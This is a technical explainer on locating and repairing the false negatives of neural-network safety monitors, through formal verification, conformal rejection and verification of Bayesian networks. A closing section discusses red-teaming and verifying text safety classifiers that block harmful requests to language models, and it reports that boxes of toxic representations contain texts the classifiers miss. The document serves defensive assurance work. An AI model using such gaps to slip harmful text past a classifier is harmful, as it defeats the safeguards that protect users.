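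The work belongs to a wider effort at two American universities. Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a project in which an approximation of the reachable states lets a vehicle replan its mission while moving, and a deep network reduces the monitor's computing needs. The same project produced Verisig, the tool that turns a sigmoid network into a hybrid system. Verisig is a likely candidate for the verifier because its team, Ivanov and colleagues, shares several members with the drone team, and Bortolussi and colleagues describe the drone method as limited to sigmoid networks.

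A one-neuron monitor for the drone and the wall shows how a planner can use a false-negative region. Let

f(d, v) = σ(2v + 1.5 − d), with θ = 0.5.

The sigmoid is at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least 0, so the monitor warns if d ≤ 2v + 1.5. It misses the states with

2v + 1.5 < d ≤ 2v + 2,

a strip half a metre deep that exists at every speed. At 5 metres per second, for example, the monitor gives no warning at a distance of 11.8 metres. A planner that knows the strip can subtract half a metre from each measured distance before it calls the monitor, and all the misses disappear.

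For a realistic drone, the user first has to describe the truly positive states. One way is to run reachability analysis on whole boxes of states before the flight. A box counts as negative if the analysis proves that no state in it leads to danger, and everything outside the proven boxes forms a set P+. A verifier can then check whether the network warns throughout P+. The analysis can be slow because it isn't repeated during the flight, but if it is imprecise, P+ becomes larger and a network that warns throughout it raises more false alarms.

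The networks in these applications are small enough for current verifiers. Phan and colleagues used only 30 hidden neurons. The nerve cell model has two variables, so a complete map of its false-negative region looks feasible. A complete map does not look feasible for the helicopter, because halving the range of each of its 29 variables once would give 537 million boxes.

A proof also covers only the disturbances included in the model. If the real wind can add 1.5 metres per second, states up to 2v + 3 metres from the wall are positive, and the corrected monitor misses a strip one metre deep. The project described on Penn Engineering's page therefore combines design-time analysis, which gives guarantees under stated assumptions, with monitoring during operation to detect when those assumptions fail.

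### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Neural Predictive Monitoring, a method by Bortolussi and colleagues, deals with the same errors as the network makes predictions, rather than searching for false-negative regions in advance. A second classifier classifies each prediction as reliable or unreliable. If a prediction is unreliable, the system can switch to a safe mode or run the slow model checker to get the true label.

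The main version measures uncertainty by conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases whose labels are known. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on n labelled states that it did not see in training. For each, compute a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the likelihood that the network gave to the true label.
2. For a new state, compute the strangeness that each possible label would have.
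3. For each label, count the k labelled states that are at least as strange, and compute p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

(The published formula also breaks ties at random.) A low p means that the label would be unusual for this network.

Suppose there are 999 labelled states, and the network gives a new state a likelihood of 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive". The strangeness of "negative" is 0.1. If 40 of the labelled states are at least that strange, the p of "negative" is 41/1,000 = 0.041. The strangeness of "positive" is 0.9. If only one labelled state is at least that strange, the p of "positive" is 2/1,000 = 0.002.

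The prediction's credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, here 4.1%. Its confidence is 1 minus the p-value of the other label, here 99.8%. "Positive" looks very unlikely for this state, but "negative" does not fit well either, because the network's correct predictions are usually much more clear-cut. A monitor might reject this prediction despite its high confidence.

Conformal prediction guarantees that, for any chosen error level ε, the set of labels with p above ε contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The main requirement is that the new state and the labelled states come from the same distribution.

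The rejection rule has no such guarantee. Bortolussi and colleagues train a support vector classifier, which draws a boundary between two groups of points, to separate wrong predictions from correct ones using their confidence and credibility. Because wrong predictions are rare, training penalizes missing one more heavily than rejecting a correct prediction.

They compared this version with two that use Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random. Both Bayesian versions run 100 sampled networks on each state and measure uncertainty by the mean and variance of the outputs. One approximates the distribution of the weights with variational inference, and the other uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives averages over six hybrid systems, four of which also appear in the 2018 study. Errors include both misses and false alarms.

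| Version | Accuracy | Errors detected | Predictions rejected | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.68% | 99.53% | about 5% | 1 to 4 ms |
| Bayesian, variational inference | 98.95% | 86.18% | 5.19% | 13 to 31 ms |
| Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.27% | 95.27% | 9.87% | 8 to 15 ms |

The published results for the individual systems average 95.9% for detection and 11.9% for rejection, which don't quite match the last row. Bortolussi and colleagues also write that the Bayesian versions always recognise at least 85% of the errors, but variational inference detected only 74.92% of them on a system of three water tanks.

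The conformal version detected every error on five of the six systems, and 97.21% on the helicopter. These results are strong but based on few errors. On the cruise controller, the network made about 12 errors per run. If a rule catches all of 12 errors, the formula for a clean test gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 22% on the share of errors it misses. The rule also rejected about 363 of the 10,000 predictions in each run, discarding roughly 29 correct predictions for every error.

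Bortolussi and colleagues reduced the rejection rate with further training. They drew a large pool of new states, had the oracle label those that the rule rejected, and added them to the training data. One round cut the conformal version's rejection rate, which had ranged from 3.46% to 6.75% across the systems, to between 0.51% and 4.52%. On the helicopter, the network then made 51 errors instead of 79, but the rule still failed to reject about three of them.

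A weakness of the conformal version is that it treats a false negative and a true negative alike if they have the same score. Apart from random tie-breaking, its formulas for confidence and credibility depend on the state only through the network's output. In the example network, the points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.1) both score −0.1, although only the first is a false negative.

The worst false negative is at the corner (1, 0), which has the lowest score in the square. If a lower score means that "negative" is more likely, no other point gets a more confident or more credible negative prediction, so a rule that rejects doubtful predictions would accept this one.

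The method probably did well on the six systems because the networks tend to be unsure about the inputs they get wrong. Phan and colleagues observe that their classifiers' false negatives lie at the boundary between the predicted positive and negative regions, where uncertainty is high. Measuring how much sampled networks disagree could in principle reveal some confident errors, since the networks may disagree where they have seen no data, but in these tests the Bayesian versions detected fewer errors overall.

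### Guarantees on average and for every state

Bortolussi and colleagues call the verification approach complementary to their own. They say the limits of the underlying algorithms restrict it to deterministic networks with sigmoid activations, whereas their method works with any learned monitor, including probabilistic ones. Verification in general is no longer restricted to sigmoid activations, since the tool by Shi and colleagues bounds ReLU, tanh, GeLU and other functions. Networks with random weights are still difficult to verify.

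The conformal guarantee is an average over all states, which can hide the errors that matter for a monitor. If 1% of states are positive and ε is 1%, label sets that contain the true label for every negative state but for no positive state would satisfy the guarantee, because they are wrong only 1% of the time. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not apply to each label separately, and that more of the errors occur on the rarer label. A variant gives a separate guarantee for positive states by comparing each label only with past states that had that label. Bortolussi and colleagues use this variant in a further experiment, in which conformal prediction checks the rejection rule itself.

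Even the separate guarantee is an average over positive states, and the successive states of a moving system are not independent. If a drone takes two seconds to cross a false-negative region and the monitor runs ten times a second, the monitor is wrong 20 times in a row. A low average rate is therefore little reassurance, because the misses cluster in a few flights, and repeating the check during those flights does not help.

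Verification avoids this problem, since a proof covers every state in the set, however often and in whatever order the states occur. But it needs a mathematical model of the system and a description of the truly positive states, and it may not finish for a network with 29 inputs. Conformal prediction needs only labelled examples. If a monitor has few inputs and a missed unsafe state can cause a crash, the proof is worth the extra work. For a larger system, rejection may be the only practical option. A developer can also add rejection to a verified monitor to catch errors in regions the verifier left undecided.

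### Repairing the false negatives

The obvious way to fix false negatives is to add them to the training data, which Phan and colleagues do in a loop. They search for states where the network's output differs most from the true label, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They then train the network on the false negatives among these states and repeat the search until it finds no more.

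For the nerve cell, quadcopter and helicopter, 5 to 10 rounds reduced the measured miss rate to zero and slightly increased false alarms. For the powertrain, the search still found about 70 misses per round. After 150 rounds, the miss rate had fallen from 0.33% to 0.15% and the false alarm rate had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%, which is about 13 additional false alarms for each miss removed.

Phan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loop removes all false negatives in the long run under two assumptions. The first is that the network fits all its positive training states and raises no more false alarms on the training data than elsewhere. The second is that the search finds a false negative whenever one exists. A genetic algorithm can't guarantee this, but a complete verifier would if the user could describe the truly positive set exactly. An UNSAT result would then prove that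 the repair had worked.

Retraining can change the network's score anywhere, including in regions where the network used to be right. Earlier proofs therefore don't apply to the retrained network, so the developer has to run the verifier again.

Lowering the threshold is simpler. The networks in the 2018 study output a number between 0 and 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

| System | New threshold | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
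|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 0.32 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| Nerve cell | 0.06 | 0.10% | 0% | 0.37 |
| Quadcopter | 0.28 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| Quadcopter | 0.16 | 0.04% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Powertrain | 0.34 | 0.33% | 0.21% | 0.10 |

Again, a measured miss rate of zero does not rule out misses. With 10,000 test states, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.03%, and that limit holds only if the developer did not use the same states to choose the threshold.

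Lowering the threshold works well when the misses score just below it. In the one-neuron drone monitor, every miss scores at least σ(−0.5), or about 0.378, so a threshold of σ(−0.5) catches them all and causes no false alarms. In the example network, by contrast, only a threshold that labels the whole square positive catches every miss. With θ = 0, the network would still miss 12.5% of the truly positive inputs and raise a false alarm on 91.5% of the negative ones.

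A developer who knows the false-negative region can override the label there and leave the network as it is. For the example network, the rule is

if x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x2 < x1 − 0.4, label the input positive.

This removes every miss. It adds no false alarms, because the whole triangle is truly positive. Such an override only turns negative labels into positive ones, so it cannot create misses, and earlier proofs that a region has no misses remain valid.

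Approximating the region with a box inside it corrects some of the misses without causing false alarms. A box that encloses the region corrects all of them but also covers some harmless inputs.

| Repair of the example network | Missed share of positive inputs | False alarms as a share of negative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None, θ = 0.1 | 18% | 0% |
| Lower threshold, θ = 0 | 12.5% | 91.5% |
| Lower threshold, θ = −0.5 | 0% | 100% |
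| Override on the largest inner box | 9% | 0% |
| Override on the smallest enclosing box | 0% | 9% |
| Override on the exact triangle | 0% | 0% |

For a monitor that must not miss anything, the developer would choose an enclosing set and accept the false alarms.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* builds the override into the network. The user writes rules that link conditions on the input to the order of the outputs, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead, 'clear of conflict' must not come first". An added final layer reorders the outputs whenever they break a rule. If the rules don't contradict each other, the corrected network satisfies them on every input, and nobody has to verify the original network.

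The natural rule for a predictive monitor would be "if the system can reach an unsafe state, give a warning", but checking whether it can requires the reachability analysis that the network replaces. The rules therefore have to use conditions that are quick to check, such as whether a state lies in one of a list of boxes. A verifier can produce this list before the system goes into operation.

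## Why are probabilistic networks harder to verify?

An ordinary verification query concerns a single function f. The weights of a Bayesian neural network are random, so the network represents a family of functions, and an input can be a false negative for some of them but not others. Bortolussi and colleagues, who tested such networks as monitors, wrote in 2021 that verification worked only for deterministic networks. Several methods can now prove properties of probabilistic networks, but different methods prove different properties, and some of the guarantees become very weak as the network grows.

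### Weights drawn from a distribution

Ordinary training produces one number for each weight. Bayesian training starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights that seem plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with the training examples by Bayes' rule. The resulting distribution, the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the examples. Where examples are scarce, many different weights fit, and the networks they define disagree. (Some monitors use this disagreement to reject uncertain predictions.)

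Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a realistic network, because the activation functions make the formula intractable. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts the means and spreads to bring the two close. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead produces a collection of sampled weights.

To classify an input, the program draws the weights several times, runs the network with each draw and averages the outputs. The result generally differs from the output of a single run with the average weights. For example, if w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(w) is about 0.4, but ReLU of the average w is 0. Verifying the network with its mean weights therefore proves nothing about the averaged prediction.

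Random weights also pose a different problem from random inputs. A miss rate under an input distribution measures how often one fixed network misses an input. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) assume no distribution over the inputs. They draw the weights at random and require each draw to be right on every input in a region.

### Three meanings of a false negative

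Consider a network with one input x, one weight w and the score wx, where w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The threshold is 0.5, and every x from 0.6 to 1 is truly positive. "The network has a false negative" can then mean three things:

- The averaged prediction misses x. The average score is x, which is at least 0.6, so this never happens.
- A random draw misses x. This happens when w < 0.5/x, which has a probability of 20.2% at x = 0.6, 3.0% at x = 0.8 and 0.6% at x = 1.
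- A random draw misses at least one input in the region. The smallest x is the hardest, so this happens when w < 0.833, with a probability of 20.2%.

A test that drew a new weight and a new, evenly distributed x each time would measure the average over inputs. It would record a miss about 5% of the time, because most inputs are easier to classify than x = 0.6.

20.2% appears twice only because, in this example, every draw that misses any input also misses x = 0.6. Suppose instead that ten draws are equally likely and each misses a different tenth of the region. A random draw then has a 10% probability of missing any given input, but every draw misses some inputs. Wicker and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability that a draw is right on the whole region is at most the probability that it is right on any single input.

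The paper also relates this probability to the average score. If a share s of the draws scores above θ on the whole region, the average score is at least s·θ everywhere in it. The proof requires that scores are never negative, a condition the paper leaves out. The averaged prediction can still miss an input. With θ = 0.5 and s = 95%, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 0.475, because the remaining draws might score 0. If 95% of the draws score at least 0.55 on the whole region, the average is at least 0.5225 and the averaged prediction catches every input.

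The meaning that matters depends on how the system uses the network. If a monitor draws new weights for every check, the chance that ten checks in a row at x = 0.6 all miss is about one in nine million. If it draws the weights once before each flight and keeps them, about 20% of flights begin with a network that misses x = 0.6 every time. But the developer can then verify the drawn network before take-off, because it is an ordinary network with fixed weights.

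Weights drawn from a normal distribution have no upper or lower limit, so extreme values always have some probability. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) conclude that Bayesian networks are usually unsafe by default, because some draws of the weights will produce an unsafe output. They add that even a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a vehicle that sells by the million.

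### Adding up boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues compute a lower limit on the probability that a random draw misses nothing in a region. They treat the weights as if they were further inputs and verify a box of weights together with the box of inputs. If no combination breaks the property, every network in the weight box is free of misses. The algorithm repeats this many times:

1. Draw a set of weights from the approximate posterior.
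2. Build a box around it, wider for weights that vary more.
3. Propagate the weight box and the input region through the network, and keep the weight box if the bounds prove the property.
4. After the last draw, merge the boxes that overlap and add up the probabilities of all the boxes.

When the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides.

In the one-weight example, the box with w from 0.85 to 1.15 contains 54.7% of the probability. The product of two intervals is always lowest at one of their four corners, here 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, so the box passes. The box from 1.15 to 1.6 also passes and raises the total to 77.2%. The true value is 79.8%, and most of the difference comes from weights between 0.833 and 0.85, which neither box covers.

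The verifier is more likely to reject a larger box. The box from 0.7 to 1.3 contains 86.6% of the probability, but its lowest score is 0.42, so the verifier rejects all of it, including the many weights that produce no false negatives.

The same idea can also find draws that have a false negative. Every weight from 0.4 to 0.8 gives x = 0.6 a score of at most 0.48. This box contains 15.7% of the probability, so at least 15.7% of draws have a false negative, and the share without one is between 77.2% and 84.3%. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports that Wicker and others extended the method in 2023 to provide upper limits like this 84.3%.

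Wicker and colleagues applied the 2020 method to a VerticalCAS network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Two of the four properties require the network to advise a descent, or a climb, throughout a given set of encounters, so a "clear of conflict" there would violate the property. With interval arithmetic, the program took about two minutes per property and reported that at least 97% of draws satisfy each of the two. Linear bounds took about five times as long and gave slightly higher percentages.

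These figures are unreliable because the published code contains an error, which Batten and colleagues found. The code adds up the boxes' probabilities separately for each weight and then multiplies the sums, but it should multiply the probabilities within each box and then add the products. Suppose two boxes do not overlap and each covers 40% of the probability of each of two weights. Their total is 2 × 0.4² = 32%, but the code returns 0.8² = 64% because it also counts two unverified boxes that combine an interval from one box with an interval from the other. With ten weights, the correct total is 0.02% and the code returns 10.7%. Two other researchers found the same error when Batten and colleagues asked them to check the code without mentioning one. The method itself is sound, and Batten and colleagues give corrected results for the digit networks in the 2020 paper, but not for the aircraft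 network.

### Why the limit shrinks in larger networks

A box that contains 99% of the probability of each weight sounds almost complete. With 1,000 independent weights, however, it contains only

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

of the total. Adding boxes hardly helps, since even if each held as much as this one, covering everything would take more than 23,000 of them. Batten and colleagues give a similar calculation for a box that extends three standard deviations in each direction. With 1,000 weights, it contains less than 8%.

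Wider boxes solve only part of the problem. To contain 95% of the probability, a box has to extend about 4.05 standard deviations either side of the mean in each dimension for 1,000 weights, and only 5.45 for a million. But the verifier has to allow for every weight taking its worst value at the same time. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 values of 1, each multiplied by a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Within the 1,000-weight box, it can shift by 40.5 in either direction, or 128 of its own standard deviations. Such a shift practically never occurs, but the verifier still has to rule out misses there.

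Batten and colleagues improve the choice of boxes in two ways. Their first algorithm enlarges a box until verification fails. In the one-weight example, a box that starts at w = 1 and grows by 0.05 on each side at each step stops at 0.85 to 1.15. The second uses the gradient of the score to extend a box further in the directions that make a miss less likely. Raising w raises the score here, so the box could grow by 0.05 downwards and 0.2 upwards at each step. It would stop at 0.85 to 1.6, and this single box contains the full 77.2%.

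The table shows the average share of draws proven to have no error near a test image. All three methods could make the same number of calls to the bounding program. The first eight networks classify digits.

| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Pixel change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 256 | 94% | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
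| 1 × 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 50, wider posterior | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150, wider posterior | 92% | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional, small photographs | 72% | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

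Growing the boxes more than doubled the result for the networks with one hidden layer. No method proved anything for the largest digit network, which has about 1.9 million weights. The convolutional network has random weights only in its last three layers. At a pixel change of 0, the guarantee covers only the original image, so the random weights alone were enough to keep the limit at 35.6%.

The first six networks, from the 2020 paper, are also barely random. Their weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, so nearly all draws behave alike. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a proven share either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. The average of about 50% therefore comes mostly from combining images with a proven share near 100% and images with one near zero, not from half of the draws failing on a typical image. The two networks with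 wider posteriors have standard deviations of about 0.001, and both have fewer weights than most of the other digit networks.

### Bounding the averaged prediction

If a system averages many draws, the share of draws with a miss is not what its developer needs to know. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, bound the averaged prediction directly. They work backwards through the network:

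1. Average the output over the random weights of the last layer, which gives a function of the values in the last hidden layer.
2. Enclose this function between two simpler functions made of linear pieces.
3. Average those over the random weights of the previous layer, enclose the result again, and continue until the formulas contain only x.

The lowest value of the lower formula in a region is a proven lower limit on the averaged score there. The one-weight example has a single layer, whose average is x, so the limit is exactly 0.6. This proves that the averaged prediction has no false negatives.

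The method averages out the weights one layer at a time, so it needs no weight boxes and can handle normal distributions without cutting off their tails. It bounds each curved function with several linear pieces because a single line is a poor bound when the weights have no limits. Its basic form assumes that the weights of different layers are independent, as most variational inference does.

On pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, Adams and colleagues report certified lower limits that were on average 93% better than those of an earlier method, in about a thousandth of the time. The bounds can still be loose. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran BNN-DP on a digit classifier to bound the highest likelihood of a wrong label minus the likelihood of the right one. This difference lies between −1 and 1, and a positive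 value means an error. After 25 seconds, the upper and lower limits were 1.572 apart. An interval wider than 1 in this range must contain 0, so it cannot show whether the classifier's label is right.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, RAC-BNN, gave an interval only 0.1 wide in about 4 seconds. But it samples the inputs as well as the weights, so its interval contains an average over typical inputs, with a stated confidence, whereas BNN-DP covers the worst input in the region. A small group of false negatives barely changes an average, so RAC-BNN's narrower interval does not replace a proof.

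RAC-BNN is more useful for showing how bad the worst outcomes are. It estimates the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst quarter. At x = 0.6 in the one-weight example, the average score is 0.6, but the lowest quarter of draws averages 0.447, which is below the threshold. For the clothing classifier under pixel noise, Zhang and colleagues found an average of −0.191, which means the classifier was right on average. The average rose to 0.443 over the worst half of cases and 0.885 over the worst quarter, which means confident errors. Each figure has a margin of 0.1. The digit classifier stayed at −0.999 overall, over the worst half and over the worst quarter.

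The required number of samples depends on the precision, the confidence and the share of worst cases. For the digits, it ranged from 2,520 to 236,783. The formula assumes independent samples, but the paper describes combining a group of sampled inputs with a group of sampled weights. Outputs that share an input or a set of weights are not independent. Drawing a new input and new weights for every sample would give the stated confidence.

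### Restricting the weights that a controller may use

Lechner and colleagues restrict the network to safe draws of its weights. They look for the largest box around the mean weights in which no network breaks the property, and the program then discards any draw outside it.

Linear constraints normally cannot express the product of an unknown weight and an unknown neuron value. Batten and colleagues give this as the reason exact mixed-integer methods do not carry over directly to Bayesian neural networks. Lechner and colleagues avoid the problem for ReLU networks by using the fact that a ReLU's output z is never negative. If a weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, its product with z can be any number from (m − ε)z to (m + ε)z. Both limits are linear in z, so the solver can represent the product without a variable for the weight. Lechner and colleagues prove that the resulting constraints have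 a solution exactly when some network with weights in these ranges violates the property for some input.

In the one-weight example, the solver looks for an x from 0.6 to 1 and a score below 0.5 that is at least (1 − ε)x. With ε = 0.15, no such pair exists because the score is at least 0.51. With ε = 0.2, the solver finds x = 0.6 and a score of 0.48, which corresponds to w = 0.8. The largest safe ε is 1/6. Keeping only weights between 0.833 and 1.167 removes every false negative, but it discards about 40% of the draws, half of which produced no false negatives.

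The experiments use controllers with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons to choose a system's next action. Each action changes the next state, so proving one step safe is not enough. Lechner and colleagues train a second, deterministic network to mark out a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe states. A solver then checks that no permitted weights can take the system out of this set. If the check fails, they add the counterexample to the training data and continue training. If the check succeeds, the system stays safe indefinitely, even if the controller draws new weights at every step.

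| Task | Safe range, only the last layer random | Safe range, all layers random |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a linear system | ±2 standard deviations | ±0.5 |
| Balancing a pendulum | ±2 | ±1.5 |
| Avoiding a collision | ±2 | ±1.5 |

The searches took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without retraining on counterexamples, five of the six failed.

Here too, multiplying many probabilities makes the ranges more restrictive than they look. The pendulum controller has 17 weights and biases in its last layer and 65 in total. If all are independent, the box of ±2 standard deviations for the last layer contains about 45% of the original draws, and the box of ±1.5 standard deviations for all layers contains about 0.009%. A program can still sample quickly by redrawing each weight separately until it falls within its limits. But the guarantee then applies to a controller that is much less random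 than the trained one, and that controller's measure of uncertainty may no longer mean the same thing.

### Fixing a set of draws

A developer can also draw the weights a fixed number of times, store the draws and use the same ones for every input. The result is an ordinary deterministic network that contains one copy of the network for each draw and averages the copies' outputs in a final layer. Any verifier that handles one copy can in principle handle the average and find its false-negative region by the usual methods. Adams and colleagues note that their own method reduces in this case to bounding a weighted sum of deterministic networks.

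Verifying the copies separately ignores how their scores vary together. Suppose two copies have the scores x and 1.6 − x for x between 0.6 and 1. Each has a lowest score of 0.6, so averaging the two lowest scores gives a lower bound of 0.6. With linear bounds, the formulas can be averaged first, which gives 0.8 everywhere because x cancels out.

The cost is size. A hundred copies of a monitor with 30 hidden neurons have 3,000 hidden neurons, which can make a query much slower. The proof also applies only to the stored draws. If the program draws a new set for each prediction, the average of that set is random and can miss inputs that the full average catches. In the one-weight example, the risk falls quickly as the number of draws grows:

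| Draws averaged | Probability that their average misses some x in the region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

Storing the draws reduces flexibility somewhat, since a new set of draws requires a new proof, but this seems a minor drawback for a monitor that must not miss anything.

Sampling can also estimate the share of draws with a miss. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Cardelli and others that treats whether a random draw is robust as a coin toss with an unknown probability. A developer could draw 300 sets of weights and run a complete verifier on each. If every query returns UNSAT, the formula for a clean test gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of draws miss anything in the region. Each query covers every input in the region, so only the step from 300 draws to the whole distribution is statistical. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number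 of weights, which gives sampling a large advantage over weight boxes.

Batten and colleagues made a similar estimate with 50 draws and interval arithmetic. For most of their networks, the limit proven with weight boxes was still below this estimate.

### Is verification limited to deterministic networks?

The statement by Bortolussi and colleagues is accurate for Verisig and was accurate for most verifiers in 2020, which needed a fixed number for each weight. Wicker and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no earlier method with certified guarantees for Bayesian neural networks under adversarial changes to the input. Their own method was already an exception when the monitoring article appeared in 2021, and the statement is now wrong as a general claim about verification. A verifier can prove that an averaged prediction misses nothing in a region, bound the share of weight draws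 that miss something, or find a box of weights that produces no misses.

Computing an exact answer for the full distribution is still infeasible for networks of practical size. Deciding whether one fixed draw of the weights is safe is already NP-complete, and the exact share of safe draws would require the answer for every possible draw. Proven bounds exist, but weight boxes gave no useful bound for the network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, and results for the exact encoding by Lechner and colleagues cover only 16 hidden neurons.

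All these guarantees also concern the approximate posterior. If the true posterior in the one-weight example had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.2, only 71.1% of draws from it would be free of misses, which is below the proven lower limit of 77.2%. The limit still holds for the deployed program, which draws its weights from the approximation. But none of the proofs bounds the distance between the approximation and the true posterior, so 77.2% cannot be read as the probability, given the training data, that the classifier is right throughout the region.

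## Can the false negatives of a text safety classifier be located this way?

Companies use text safety classifiers, which score how harmful a text is, to block dangerous requests to language models. Developers look for false negatives mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful texts past the classifier. Kezins and colleagues point out that red-teaming rules out only the attacks that someone has tried. They applied verification to three classifiers and got SAT in every case, but those results add little to what an ordinary test on the same texts would reveal.

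### Why text is harder than sensor readings

A verifier works on continuous sets such as boxes, whereas texts are separate points. There are also too many texts to test them all. Chen and colleagues note that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens.

Researchers therefore verify sets of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts inside a network. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but most points in that space correspond to no text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an embedding puts sentences with different meanings close together. In one of their examples, a language model asked to rephrase a question about whether the listener is human produced one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. A box that contains the embeddings of both questions has no single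 correct label.

Harmfulness has no formula, so nobody can write the set of truly harmful texts as inequalities. A small neighbourhood around a known harmful text is a poor substitute, because adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Errors in the bounds also accumulate from layer to layer of a transformer, so proofs about a whole network work only for small networks. Chen and colleagues excluded BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, from their tests for this reason.

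### Checking only the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid the deep part of the network. A transformer classifier turns a text into a list x of d numbers, its representation, and the last layer then computes

z = w·x + b, f(x) = σ(z).

They verify only this last layer. They run 10,000 texts labelled toxic through the transformer and describe the truly positive set as a box containing the resulting representations. Each coordinate x_i in the box lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i.

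The sigmoid σ rises with z, so the lowest score in the box occurs where z is lowest. Since z is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the coordinates of a box vary independently, each term can take its own minimum. For a positive weight w_i that minimum is at l_i, and for a negative one it is at u_i. Hence

z_min = Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i) + b.

For w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, with x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 3, the minimum is 2·1 − 1·3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.378. This is below a threshold of 0.48, so the answer is SAT. The formula is exact and needs only one step per coordinate, even though the box has 2^d corners.

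Before drawing the box, Kezins and colleagues rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the representations vary most, as Casadio and colleagues had done to get tighter boxes. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the rotation introduces no error. In another version, they use a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of representations and draw a separate box around each group.

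### Three classifiers and their boxes

The three classifiers are adapted versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which Kezins and colleagues trained on a general safety dataset. The toxic texts come from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated statements. Each classifier has two thresholds. The "optimal" one best balances catching harmful texts and passing benign ones. The "pessimistic" one is the lowest score of any harmful text in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign texts, so it catches every harmful text in that set. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

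| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | Pessimistic threshold | Benign flagged | Lowest score among the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.13 | 59 of 100 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.15 | 83 of 100 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.80 | 3 of 100 | 0.003 |

Kezins and colleagues tested whether the boxes capture toxicity in general by building them from 9,900 toxic texts and counting how many of 100 others fell inside. The single box contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using several boxes raised the share for Llama to at most 28% and lowered it for GPT-2 to about 61%.

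They attribute the 23% to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a wide area, but the number of dimensions alone could explain much of it. On any one axis, a new text falls outside the range of 9,900 others with probability 2/9,901. Llama's representations have 4,096 axes. If the axes were independent, a new text would be inside the box on all of them with probability

(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 44%.

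The same formula gives 86% for the 768 axes of the standard GPT-2, which is close to the measured 83%. Llama's result is lower than the formula predicts, perhaps partly because the rotation fits the 9,900 texts more closely than it fits new ones.

The boxes also contain benign texts. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56% for GPT-2's single box. By the usual definition of precision, about 65 of the 100 benign texts fell inside the box. The paper instead describes precision as the share of benign texts left outside, which would put 44 of them inside.

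For the final check, they rebuilt the boxes from all 10,000 toxic texts. The verifier returned SAT for all three classifiers at both thresholds, with single boxes and with clusters.

### What the SAT answers add to testing

The last column of the table shows that, for each classifier, at least one of the 10,000 texts scores below both thresholds. A box that contains this text contains a point below the threshold, so the result for the single boxes must be SAT.

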